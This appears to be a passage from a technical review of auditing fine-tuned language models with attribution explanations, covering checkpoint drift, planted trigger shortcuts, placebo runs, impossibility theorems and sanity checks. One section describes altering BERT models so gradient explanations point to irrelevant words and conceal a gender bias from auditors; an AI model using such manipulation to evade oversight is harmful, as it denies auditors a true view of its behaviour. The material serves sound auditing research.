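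The auditor should also explain the same label at every checkpoint. If a model calls a review negative at one checkpoint and positive at the next, an auditor who explains the predicted label each time will be comparing the evidence for "negative" with the evidence for "positive".

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, always explains the correct label and measures what the paper calls explanation drift. If eⱼ is the score of token j, the first step turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

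share(j) = |eⱼ| / Σₖ |eₖ|

The drift for an input x between two consecutive epochs (full passes through the training data) is then

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(sharesₜ(x), sharesₜ₋₁(x))

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the tokens in the two explanations. If the order stays the same, the drift is 0, and if the two orders are unrelated, it is about 1. Averaging over the probe set gives one value per epoch, Dₜ.

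Since the measure uses only the order of the tokens, it can miss large changes and register trivial ones. Suppose the top token's share rises from 30% to 90% and the order stays the same. The drift is 0, although the model now seems to depend almost entirely on that token. Now suppose the ten least important tokens of a 20-token sentence have nearly equal scores and their order reverses. The drift is 0.25, although nothing important has changed.

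Dhayalkar uses the drift values to find a "stabilization point", the epoch from which the explanations stay stable. With a window of two epochs, it is the first epoch t for which

(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median(D₂, …, D_T)

where T is the number of epochs. The threshold comes from the run itself, so nobody has to tune it on out-of-domain data.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small BERT-type models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on SST-2 and on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, and each setting had three seeds. The probe set had 500 validation examples, and the token scores came from gradient times input.

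The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run. On average, the best accuracy in any epoch was only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher than at epoch 3. Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence a model uses settles early and that further training adds little accuracy.

### Why the answer was always epoch 3

Five epochs give only four drift values, because the first compares epoch 2 with epoch 1. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.16. The threshold is their median, which is the average of the middle two, or 0.25. The first pair, epochs 2 and 3, averages 0.40, which is too high. The next pair, epochs 3 and 4, averages exactly 0.25, which is low enough, so the stabilization point is epoch 3.

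The same happens with any steadily falling curve. The middle two values are always D₃ and D₄, so the threshold is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average of D₂ and D₃ is above the threshold because D₂ is larger than D₄, and the average of D₃ and D₄ equals it, so the rule always stops at 3. The answer is still 3 if the curve doesn't fall at every step, as long as D₂ is the largest value and D₃ isn't the smallest.

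The result also depends on the length of the run. For a steadily falling curve, the same rule gives epoch 6 in a ten-epoch run and epoch 11 in a twenty-epoch run, so the "stabilization point" is roughly the halfway mark. The paper's wording of the rule differs slightly from its formula. The wording requires drift to stay below the threshold in each epoch of the window, which would always give epoch 4 for a steadily falling curve over five epochs.

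So the agreement between models, tasks and seeds isn't evidence that explanations settle at epoch 3. Drift was generally highest at the start, but this is unsurprising because a model's weights usually change less as it fits the training data. The measure also misses everything that happens in the first epoch, when the model sees every training example once. In the few-shot audit, BERT had already improved markedly after nine reviews, so an auditor who wants to find when a shortcut first appears needs several checkpoints before the end of the first epoch.

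### Stable evidence can be wrong

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding a trigger token that matched the label to the start of 80% of the training examples, but to none of the validation examples. Dhayalkar then tracked the shortcut by measuring the token's average share of the attribution on 200 training examples that contained it.

In the plotted run, this share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attribution can reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not show. The best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the ordinary runs, but a developer without an ordinary run for comparison might not notice the drop.

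The stabilization point was again epoch 3 in every run, so it could not distinguish models trained with a planted shortcut from those trained without one. Low drift is no reason to trust a checkpoint, because a model can settle just as firmly on a bad rule as on a good one. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping near the stabilization point may preserve robustness, but the experiments include no out-of-domain test.

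The trigger's share of the attribution is more useful than the drift because it measures reliance on specific suspected tokens. It still needs a control, because the triggers always came first in the text, a position that some gradient methods favour anyway. An auditor could put the same tokens in front of the same texts and measure their share in a model trained without them. Gradient times input is also a weak choice here, since it performed poorly on BERT and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT.

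### Runs that settle on different explanations

Drift within one run doesn't show whether another run on the same data would produce the same explanations. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, tested this with CamemBERT, a French model similar to RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the classification head, the order of the training texts and which neurons the training procedure temporarily switched off.

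The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6%, but their explanations varied far more. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the tokens. Between runs, the explanations had a correlation of only 0.15 for one short news text and 0.39 for another, where identical explanations would give 1 and random ones 0. The correlations were no higher among the 100 models with the closest accuracies (0.13 and 0.38). For one article, the explanations for two of the models highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while those for a third highlighted the political actors, such as "gouvernement".

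The amount of variation depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained RoBERTa on ten-word sentences in which one class contained "John" and the other "James". The explanations were almost identical across seeds. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, explanations for that class correlated at about 0.7 with the average explanation. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.15 and 0.39, because averaging removes much of the noise. A single planted token is therefore the easiest case, and an auditor who uses it to estimate noise will underestimate the noise on a real task.

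More training may not make explanations from different runs agree more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked tokens by attention in five DistilBERT models fine-tuned on SST-2 with different seeds. The order was unstable for 14.5% of token pairs both after one epoch and after three.

### Olmo-3 from one training stage to the next

For a model that generates text, the auditor has to choose which output to follow. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, follow the choice between two tokens, one that starts an error and one that would have avoided it. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a travel plan without commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have been acceptable. They explain the difference between the two tokens' raw scores:

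Δ = score(wrong token) − score(better token)

AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for models that use attention, divides Δ among the earlier tokens. A token with positive relevance pushes the model towards the error, and one with negative relevance pushes it towards the better choice. In a test on 60 failure cases, the highest-ranked tokens were masked until the model no longer scored the wrong token above the better one. This took 1.7 masked tokens on average with AttnLRP, compared with 3.7 with a plain gradient method.

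Tan and colleagues then applied the method to Olmo-3-7B-Think, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with public checkpoints. They took prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and selected cases that the model got wrong after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. They explained the same choices at later checkpoints: eight from supervised fine-tuning, one after direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and three from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

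The average Δ fell steadily over training. To see where the change came from, Tan and colleagues divided the text into the instruction ("not allowed to use any commas"), the query (the rest of the task) and the answer so far.

| Stage of training | Change in relevance |
|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | Largest fall, mainly in the query and the answer so far |
| Steps 8,000 to 10,000 | Second marked fall, again mainly in the query and the answer |
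| Supervised fine-tuning as a whole | Steadier fall in the instruction |
| Preference optimization | All three parts become more negative |
| Reinforcement learning | Smaller changes |

They suggest that early fine-tuning makes the model pay more attention to the task and rely less on simply continuing its own previous words.

How the study selected cases makes the first drop hard to interpret. Every case was an error at step 1,000, and the study's general selection rule required Δ above 1. Some of these errors were probably close to chance, and would have disappeared at another checkpoint even if the model hadn't improved overall. This effect should be strongest between step 1,000 and the next checkpoint, where the study found its largest change. Following cases that the model got right at step 1,000, or selecting errors at step 8,000 and tracing them backwards, would show how much of the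 drop comes from selection.

The relevance scores are also a breakdown of Δ, so they tend to fall when Δ falls. How the fall is divided among the parts of the prompt is more informative. If the model had improved mainly by relying more on the instruction, the instruction's relevance should have changed most, but the largest changes were in other parts of the prompt. With only one training run, it is also unclear whether the drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000 would recur with a different seed.

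### Why subtracting explanations isn't enough

One way to compare two models is to explain each and subtract one set of scores from the other. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue in their position paper that this is a useful first step but doesn't explain the change. The difference in scores can show that a token's score rose without showing that the rise altered the model's behaviour or that the new training data caused it.

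They illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model that they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. It recommended urgent care in 29.0% of 93 urgent scenarios before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. For one prompt, integrated gradients gave "headache" the highest score in the fine-tuned model. But when the researchers subtracted the original model's scores, they found that "mild" had risen the most with all three fine-tuning seeds, a change that an auditor looking only at the fine-tuned model would have missed.

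This is weak evidence that the model had learned to play down symptoms. It comes from a single prompt, and the published comparison of token scores doesn't include a model fine-tuned on good advice. Fine-tuning on good advice might also have increased the score for "mild", since a doctor has good reason to consider how severe a symptom is.

Subtraction can also mislead if the auditor first converts the scores into shares of their total. Suppose "mild", "headache" and "fever" have scores of 2, 4 and 4, and fine-tuning raises only the score for "mild", to 6. The share of "headache" then falls from 40% to 29%, although its own score hasn't changed. Auditors should therefore report the raw scores next to the shares.

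Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining a change. Four of them matter most for following explanations across checkpoints:

- **Aligned inputs.** The auditor uses the same prompts, target outputs and settings for both models.
- **Robustness.** The result holds when the auditor rewords the prompts or repeats the training with other seeds.
- **Specificity.** The auditor compares the change with the effect of a placebo, a similar fine-tuning run without the suspected cause.
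- **Causal tests.** Changing the suspected factor changes the behaviour.

For the causal test, the researchers copied the original model's internal state at one late layer into the fine-tuned model. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 10.8 to 22.6%, while copying an early layer had no such effect. The result shows that the late layer matters, but the experiment didn't test the word "mild". Auditors also need to find when the change began. The researchers list this as an open question in their example because they analysed no intermediate checkpoints.

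The paper answers three objections, one of which is that behavioural tests are enough because they already show what changed and when. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that tests only describe the change, whereas an explanation can help predict and prevent later failures. But their experiments don't show an explanation predicting a new failure, and the drop in urgent-care recommendations would be reason enough to withhold this model even without an explanation. The explanation is more useful for deciding what to fix.

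Another objection is that ordinary explanation methods suffice. The reply is the underdetermination argument, which the "mild" example supports. Critics could also say that researchers already compare checkpoints and don't need a new framework. Ciaperoni and colleagues answer that existing comparisons lack common standards and can produce plausible but incompatible results. The case for placebo runs is the most convincing part of this reply.

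### What a placebo run reveals

Fine-tuning changes a model even when the new data is harmless. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning first. If an auditor compared a model trained on harmful advice with only the original model, they would attribute the entire drop in refusals to the harmful advice. Kaplan therefore uses the model trained on correct answers to the same questions as the baseline for comparison.

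If both runs start from the same model, its value cancels out:

effect of the suspected data = (adapted − start) − (placebo − start) = adapted − placebo

In the Qwen2.5-0.5B example, the placebo model trained on correct advice recommended urgent care in 36.6% of the scenarios. The estimated effect of the harmful advice is therefore 10.8 − 36.6 = −25.8 points, a larger drop than the 18.3 points measured against the original model.

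The cancellation also avoids the problem of the random classification head. An auditor can give the real run and the placebo run the same random head and compare them afterwards, without using the untrained model as a reference.

Comparison with a placebo model can also overturn a conclusion. Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent scenarios and tested Llama-3.1-8B. The added words significantly increased the original model's urgent-care recommendations. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, they made almost no difference (it recommended urgent care 2.2% of the time without them and 3.2% with them). A placebo model trained on creative writing showed no significant response to the added words either, so the result doesn't show that the harmful advice in particular made the model ignore signs of urgency.

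The experiment can't show whether the harmful advice caused the loss of sensitivity, although Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the loss isn't specific to the medical training. The two fine-tuned models' responses differed by 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points in one direction to 7.5 in the other.

The placebo determines what the comparison can show. Training on creative writing controls for the effects of fine-tuning in general, while training on correct answers to the same medical questions also controls for the subject. For a classifier that may rely on written ratings, a suitable placebo is the same reviews with the ratings removed.

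### A procedure for checkpoints

1. Write down the suspected feature and how large a change would matter. Choose an explanation method that has found a similar planted shortcut.
2. Set aside about 500 inputs as a probe set. Balance the labels and include inputs with and without the feature, as well as some in which it points to the wrong label.
3. Prepare a placebo dataset of the same size that differs only in the suspected cause.
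4. Train on the real data and on the placebo data with at least three seeds each. Use the same starting model, settings and number of steps, and give each pair of runs the same seed.
5. Save the starting model, several checkpoints from the first epoch and one from the end of each later epoch.
6. Explain the same label for every probe input at every checkpoint. Record the feature's raw score and share, along with accuracy on the inputs where the feature misleads.
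7. At each checkpoint, subtract the placebo result from the real result and compare the gap with the variation between seeds. The onset is the first checkpoint where the gap is clearly larger than this variation and remains so.

With three seeds, this takes six training runs. Explaining 500 inputs at each of eight checkpoints per run produces 24,000 explanations. Integrated gradients with 100 steps would require 2.4 million forward and backward passes, a hundred times as many as the gradient norm. An auditor could therefore use the gradient norm at every checkpoint and a slower method only around the apparent onset.

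Adding more probe inputs does not make up for having too few seeds. When Kaplan measured traits such as power-seeking from the models' internal activations, two runs with different seeds differed on some traits by up to about 20% of the full effect of harmful training. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%.

Suppose written ratings receive 28% of the attribution after training on the original reviews and 20% after training on reviews without ratings, and the gap varies by about 3 points between pairs of runs. The 8-point difference suggests that training on ratings made the model rely on them more. But ratings still receive 20% when the training data has none, so deleting them from that data might not fix the fault. The auditor would still have to change the ratings in the probe reviews to find out whether they affect the predictions.

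## How explanations miss faults and raise false alarms

An explanation can highlight sensible words and score each of them correctly even when the model hasn't learned the intended task. Scores for separate words don't show how the model combines them, and a shortcut may differ from the intended task only in how it combines the words.

### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a review contains both the word "superb" and the rating "9/10", and a classifier gives it a positive score of 1. Without either feature the score would be 0. The classifier might follow any of three rules:

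- **AND:** the score is 1 only if both features are present.
- **OR:** the score is 1 if at least one feature is present.
- **Average:** each feature adds ½.

Shapley values can't distinguish these rules, because each feature gets ½ under every one. The values must add up to the total change in the output, which is 1, and features that play the same role must get the same value. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists both requirements among the four axioms that define the Shapley value.

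| Rule | Shapley value of each feature | Output after removing one feature | Interaction score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | 0 | +1 |
| OR | ½ | 1 | −1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The OR classifier is the most worrying because "9/10" alone is enough for it to label a review positive. It would mislabel a scathing review that mentioned another critic's 9/10 rating of the film. The interaction scores in the last column distinguish the rules, but the auditor has to compute them for pairs of words.

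If the auditor writes the rules as the smooth functions x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 and uses a baseline of 0, integrated gradients also give ½ for all three. The plain gradients at the actual input are 1, 0 and ½, which match the drop in the output after removing one feature. They match because each function is linear in each feature, and they would not match for a function that flattens out.

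Features with equal scores can also have unequal effects. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the features are independent and have mean 0. For an input where all three equal 1, each has a Shapley value of 1, but changing X₂ or X₃ alone moves the output twice as far as the same change to X₁.

### The same words, with and without reasoning

The AND rule also shows why word scores can't distinguish an inference model that reasons from one that only checks for shared words. For example, both models answer "entailment" for the premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor".

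Suppose hiding "banker", "saw" or "actor" in the hypothesis stops both models from answering "entailment". Both then follow an AND rule with three features, so each word gets a Shapley value of one third in both models. The models differ on the hypothesis "The actor saw the banker", for which only the word-checking model would answer "entailment". More computation on the original pair wouldn't reveal this difference, because hiding words never changes their order.

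Fine-tuned models rely on overlap. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed it from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, the probability of "entailment" fell by about 15 percentage points on average.

Scores for a model's internal parts can be just as ambiguous. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". A neuron causes the choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The model is biased if the neuron responds to the profession, but if it responds to the person's gender, it is only following Spanish grammar. An auditor can't tell which is true from examples like the training data, no matter how carefully they explain the model's outputs.

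### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that problems of this kind extend far beyond toy rules. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
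- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its actual value, and decides from the scores alone. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a model that reacts to the feature, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that doesn't. If the method has to work for every model in the class, then

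sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A model with a single feature shows why an attribution score doesn't determine how the model behaves near the actual input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value be 1. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), so if f(1) is 0.9 and f(0) is 0.2, the score is 0.7. Every model with these two outputs gets that score, whether it is steep near 1 or so flat there that small changes to the feature don't affect the output. Two models can also be identical near 1 and get different scores because they differ at 0. The proof constructs a model for any combination of score and local behaviour.

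The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

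Linear models escape the theorem, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Plain gradients also escape it if the question is about sufficiently small changes, because they don't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, the auditor can query the model repeatedly. Suppose its output can't change faster than a rate L, and the auditor tries n random values of one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a simple test then raises no false alarms and detects a change of size ε with probability

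1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Sixty queries give a 95% chance of detection if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.05. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. In one example with ten features, more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so it doesn't show that explanations fail for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on the image datasets.

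The experiments didn't include text, and the theorem fits text only loosely. It applies to small movements of a token's embedding, whereas an auditor usually wants to know what happens when a word is removed. The AND and OR rules are more relevant to that question. The theorem is also consistent with the fact that integrated gradients often find planted tokens. It doesn't assume that a model was trained on a strong planted shortcut, and a planted test gives the auditor evidence about that special case.

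### Explanations that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks of whether an explanation depends on what a model has learned, and applied them to image classifiers. In the parameter check, the researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the data check, they trained a second model on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of its training examples right, which it could do only by memorising them. If an explanation stays nearly the same in either check, it can't show what the original model learned.

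Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed the parameter check because its pictures hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

When integrated gradients and gradient times input were used to explain a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable in the explanations after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture shows through and makes a meaningless explanation look reasonable.

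This doesn't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks on a BERT sentiment classifier, using only a handful of inputs. After they randomised its weights, the integrated-gradients scores no longer resembled the originals (median cosine similarity close to 0). They suggest that embeddings lack the visible structure of images, and that positive and negative values cancel out when the method adds them into one score per token.

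Whether a method passes a sanity check on images also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. So failing the original check doesn't prove a method is useless for every task.

Passing the parameter check is also weak evidence that a method is reliable. Integrated gradients depend on BERT's weights, yet with a poor baseline they often missed planted tokens. An auditor can use the check to reject a method with little effort, but still needs a planted shortcut to find out whether the method ranks the right words first.

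### Explanations that a developer has manipulated

A developer who wants to hide a fault may be able to change the explanations without changing the predictions. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT-based models so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The predictions stayed the same for 99% of sentiment inputs and 98% of inference inputs.

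The gradient method ranked the first word of the sentence highest in 8.3% of cases for the original sentiment model and 99.5% for the altered one. Altering a heavily gender-biased classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians raised the share of biographies whose first word ranked highest from about 6% to 97%, so an auditor who relied on gradients would have missed the bias.

Integrated gradients were the most resistant to the manipulation. For the sentiment model, their figure rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, although a stronger form of the manipulation raised it to 47.8%. Wang and colleagues point out that integrated gradients give equal scores to two models that make the same predictions on all inputs, but plain gradients do too. Completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the change in the output, may explain the resistance better because it leaves less room for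 large misleading values.

Earlier studies manipulated attention weights and LIME explanations, so switching to another explanation method isn't a full defence. The risk is greatest when a company supplies a finished model to an outside auditor. A team that audits its own fine-tuned model has less reason to suspect deliberate manipulation, but it can't assume that a model with normal predictions has informative gradients.

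### Looking for an unknown fault

In most tests of explanations, the evaluator knows which fault to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the case where the evaluator does not. They trained image models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds.

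They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For bone age, that class was always "pre-puberty".

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they used a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class, then added the signal:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the marked class

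If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for a signal, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then compared explanations by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They used three measures:

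- **Known signal:** how closely a faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal matches an ideal one that marks only the signal. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar a faulty and a sound model's explanations are for ordinary images without the signal. A high value means that the faulty model looks normal.
- **False alarm:** how similar a sound and a faulty model's explanations are for images with the signal. A variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal "faulty" one. High is bad in both versions.

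The table shows some of the bone-age results. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input.

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: faulty model and ideal explanation | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: sound model and ideal "faulty" explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: faulty and sound models, ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
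| Blur: faulty model and ideal explanation | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the image, the first three methods marked it fairly well in faulty models, but they also marked it in models that didn't use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.56. The gap in similarity between faulty and sound models was only 0.09 for the gradient and 0.21 for integrated gradients. This gap disappeared for dog breeds, where the plain gradient explanations of sound models were closer to the "faulty" ideal (0.76) than those of faulty models (0.71).

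Guided backpropagation seems best at finding a known tag, but it also produced the most similar explanations for sound and faulty models. Its explanations hardly depend on the model's weights, so a tag with sharp edges may stand out whichever model it is used on.

None of the methods marked the blur well when compared with the ideal explanation. A background blur has no obvious outline for a heatmap to highlight, and the model may respond to it anywhere in the background.

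Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the auditor defines with example images, such as images with a tag. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it was less prone to false alarms. It missed the blur, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any of the signals. Influence functions ranked training images that contained the signal at the top, but only if the auditor had chosen a test image that also contained it.

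### Would people reject the faulty model?

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the two groups got a hint about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
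|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no explanation led people to reject the faulty models. With a hint, only concept activation did, with a median of 2. SmoothGrad did poorly even though the participants knew what kind of signal to look for.

The explanations helped a little even without a hint. People who saw them gave faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the group without explanations, and these differences were statistically significant. Those who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation also rated sound models one point higher than faulty ones. A neutral rating of 3 is enough to make someone hesitate, but they need more than that to decide whether to release a model.

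Median ratings on a five-point scale are also coarse. Among people who had a hint but no explanation, the sound model received a lower median rating than the faulty one, which is hard to explain except as noise. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so experienced auditors might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people will notice an unexpected fault just because an explanation contains a trace of it.

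### A real difference or ordinary variation

One of the 2022 results is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that explanations give no warning of unknown faults. For ordinary X-rays without a tag, the first three methods' explanations of sound and faulty models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. If the faulty models' explanations had looked normal, the similarity should have been high.

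Retraining may account for the difference. Two sound models that differ only in their random seed might also produce explanations with a similarity of 0.37, in which case the figure would not be evidence about the tag. The three measures don't include this comparison. Even if the difference is real, an auditor with only one model would have to train a sound one for comparison to detect it.

Retraining a text model can greatly change its explanations, as Bogaert and colleagues showed with news classifiers, but the amount of change varies by task. Loncour and colleagues found that explanations were more stable when models classified scientific abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics (99.8% accuracy) than when they separated news from opinion (about 96%). They suggest this is because the abstracts contain more distinctive vocabulary, although the texts also differed in length and language.

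One theoretical reason for this instability is that when two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, a ranking that places one such feature above the other can't be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. In one of its examples, the top SHAP feature is income in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary, because the choice between equally good models is arbitrary.

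When explanations differ between copies of a model trained with different seeds, they may still be right about each copy. If one copy of a sentiment classifier relies on "superb" and another on "9/10", their explanations should differ. Averaging the explanations over seeds would hide the second copy's fault, and that copy may be the one in use.

Some variation in explanation scores comes from the explanation method itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) isolates this variation by holding the model and input fixed and changing only SHAP's random choices, which alone can produce different scores. An auditor should therefore repeat the explanation on one unchanged model before attributing any difference to training.

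### A classifier that detects faults from explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) designed a test that accounts for variation between training runs. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image models with different starting weights. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 30 models of each kind, where guessing gives 0.5. Because the classifier has never seen those models, it can't gain much from quirks of individual training runs.

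They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or image-wide noise in two simple datasets of geometric shapes. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients heatmaps.

| Dataset and signal | All images | Marked class, without the signal | Other classes, without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
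| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The images in the two right-hand columns don't contain the signal, so they address the problem with the 2022 study. The classifier still did better than chance every time, and on 3dshapes it was almost perfect. So a fault can change the explanations of ordinary inputs by more than they vary between runs. Cardozo and colleagues report that people often couldn't see these changes, which may explain why participants in the user study missed the faults.

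The classifier had 70 labelled examples of models with exactly the fault it was meant to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the fault can't train such a classifier, and the study doesn't show that one trained to detect reliance on stripes would also detect reliance on a square. The classifier may also have picked up some side effect of training on altered images, rather than the model's reliance on the signal. The study shows that the information exists, at least for very simple images, but not that anyone can use it to find an unexpected fault.

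Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures of the earlier study. They built one artificial heatmap that always marked the right area and another of random noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect heatmap scored 1.00 and the random one 0.97. Their own score separated the two clearly (0.82 and 0.51). The random heatmap's high score may be partly due to their simple images, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities below 0.005 between unrelated natural images. It is still a good reason to compare values such as 0.65 and 0.56 with the score of a random explanation rather than treat them as absolute measures of quality.

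An auditor of a text classifier could adapt the method to test a suspected cause. They would fine-tune many copies of the model, some with the suspicious examples and some without, and generate explanations of each copy's predictions on the same ordinary inputs. They would then test whether a second classifier can tell from the explanations which copies were trained on the suspicious examples. This is feasible for small models, since Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, but it would usually take far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

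### How far the image results apply to text

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test on text, and it concerns features known in advance. The researchers listed words for race, gender and religion, then checked whether high explanation scores for these words revealed biased predictions. They studied hate-speech detection with BERT, RoBERTa and three language models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with eight billion parameters.

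They measure bias for a single comment as the average change in the predicted label's probability when they replace the group it mentions with other groups. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and gives otherwise identical comments about Christians and Jews 0.60 and 0.70. The latter two average 0.65, so the bias is 0.15.

The best explanation methods detected biased predictions well across models and types of bias. For BERT, the best method removed each word and measured the effect. This method has an advantage because the bias measure also changes those words. For Qwen3-4B, gradient methods based on the L2 norm did best, and versions that averaged the gradient's numbers did much worse, as in the planted tests on BERT. But the explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so an auditor can use them to help decide which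 predictions to check but can't reliably use them to compare models.

These results are consistent with the image study's finding that explanations are useful when the auditor knows what to look for. They don't show whether someone would discover the bias without the word list. No study on text seems to match the 200-person experiment yet. The closest is the small 2021 test in which graduate students looked for words planted in film reviews.

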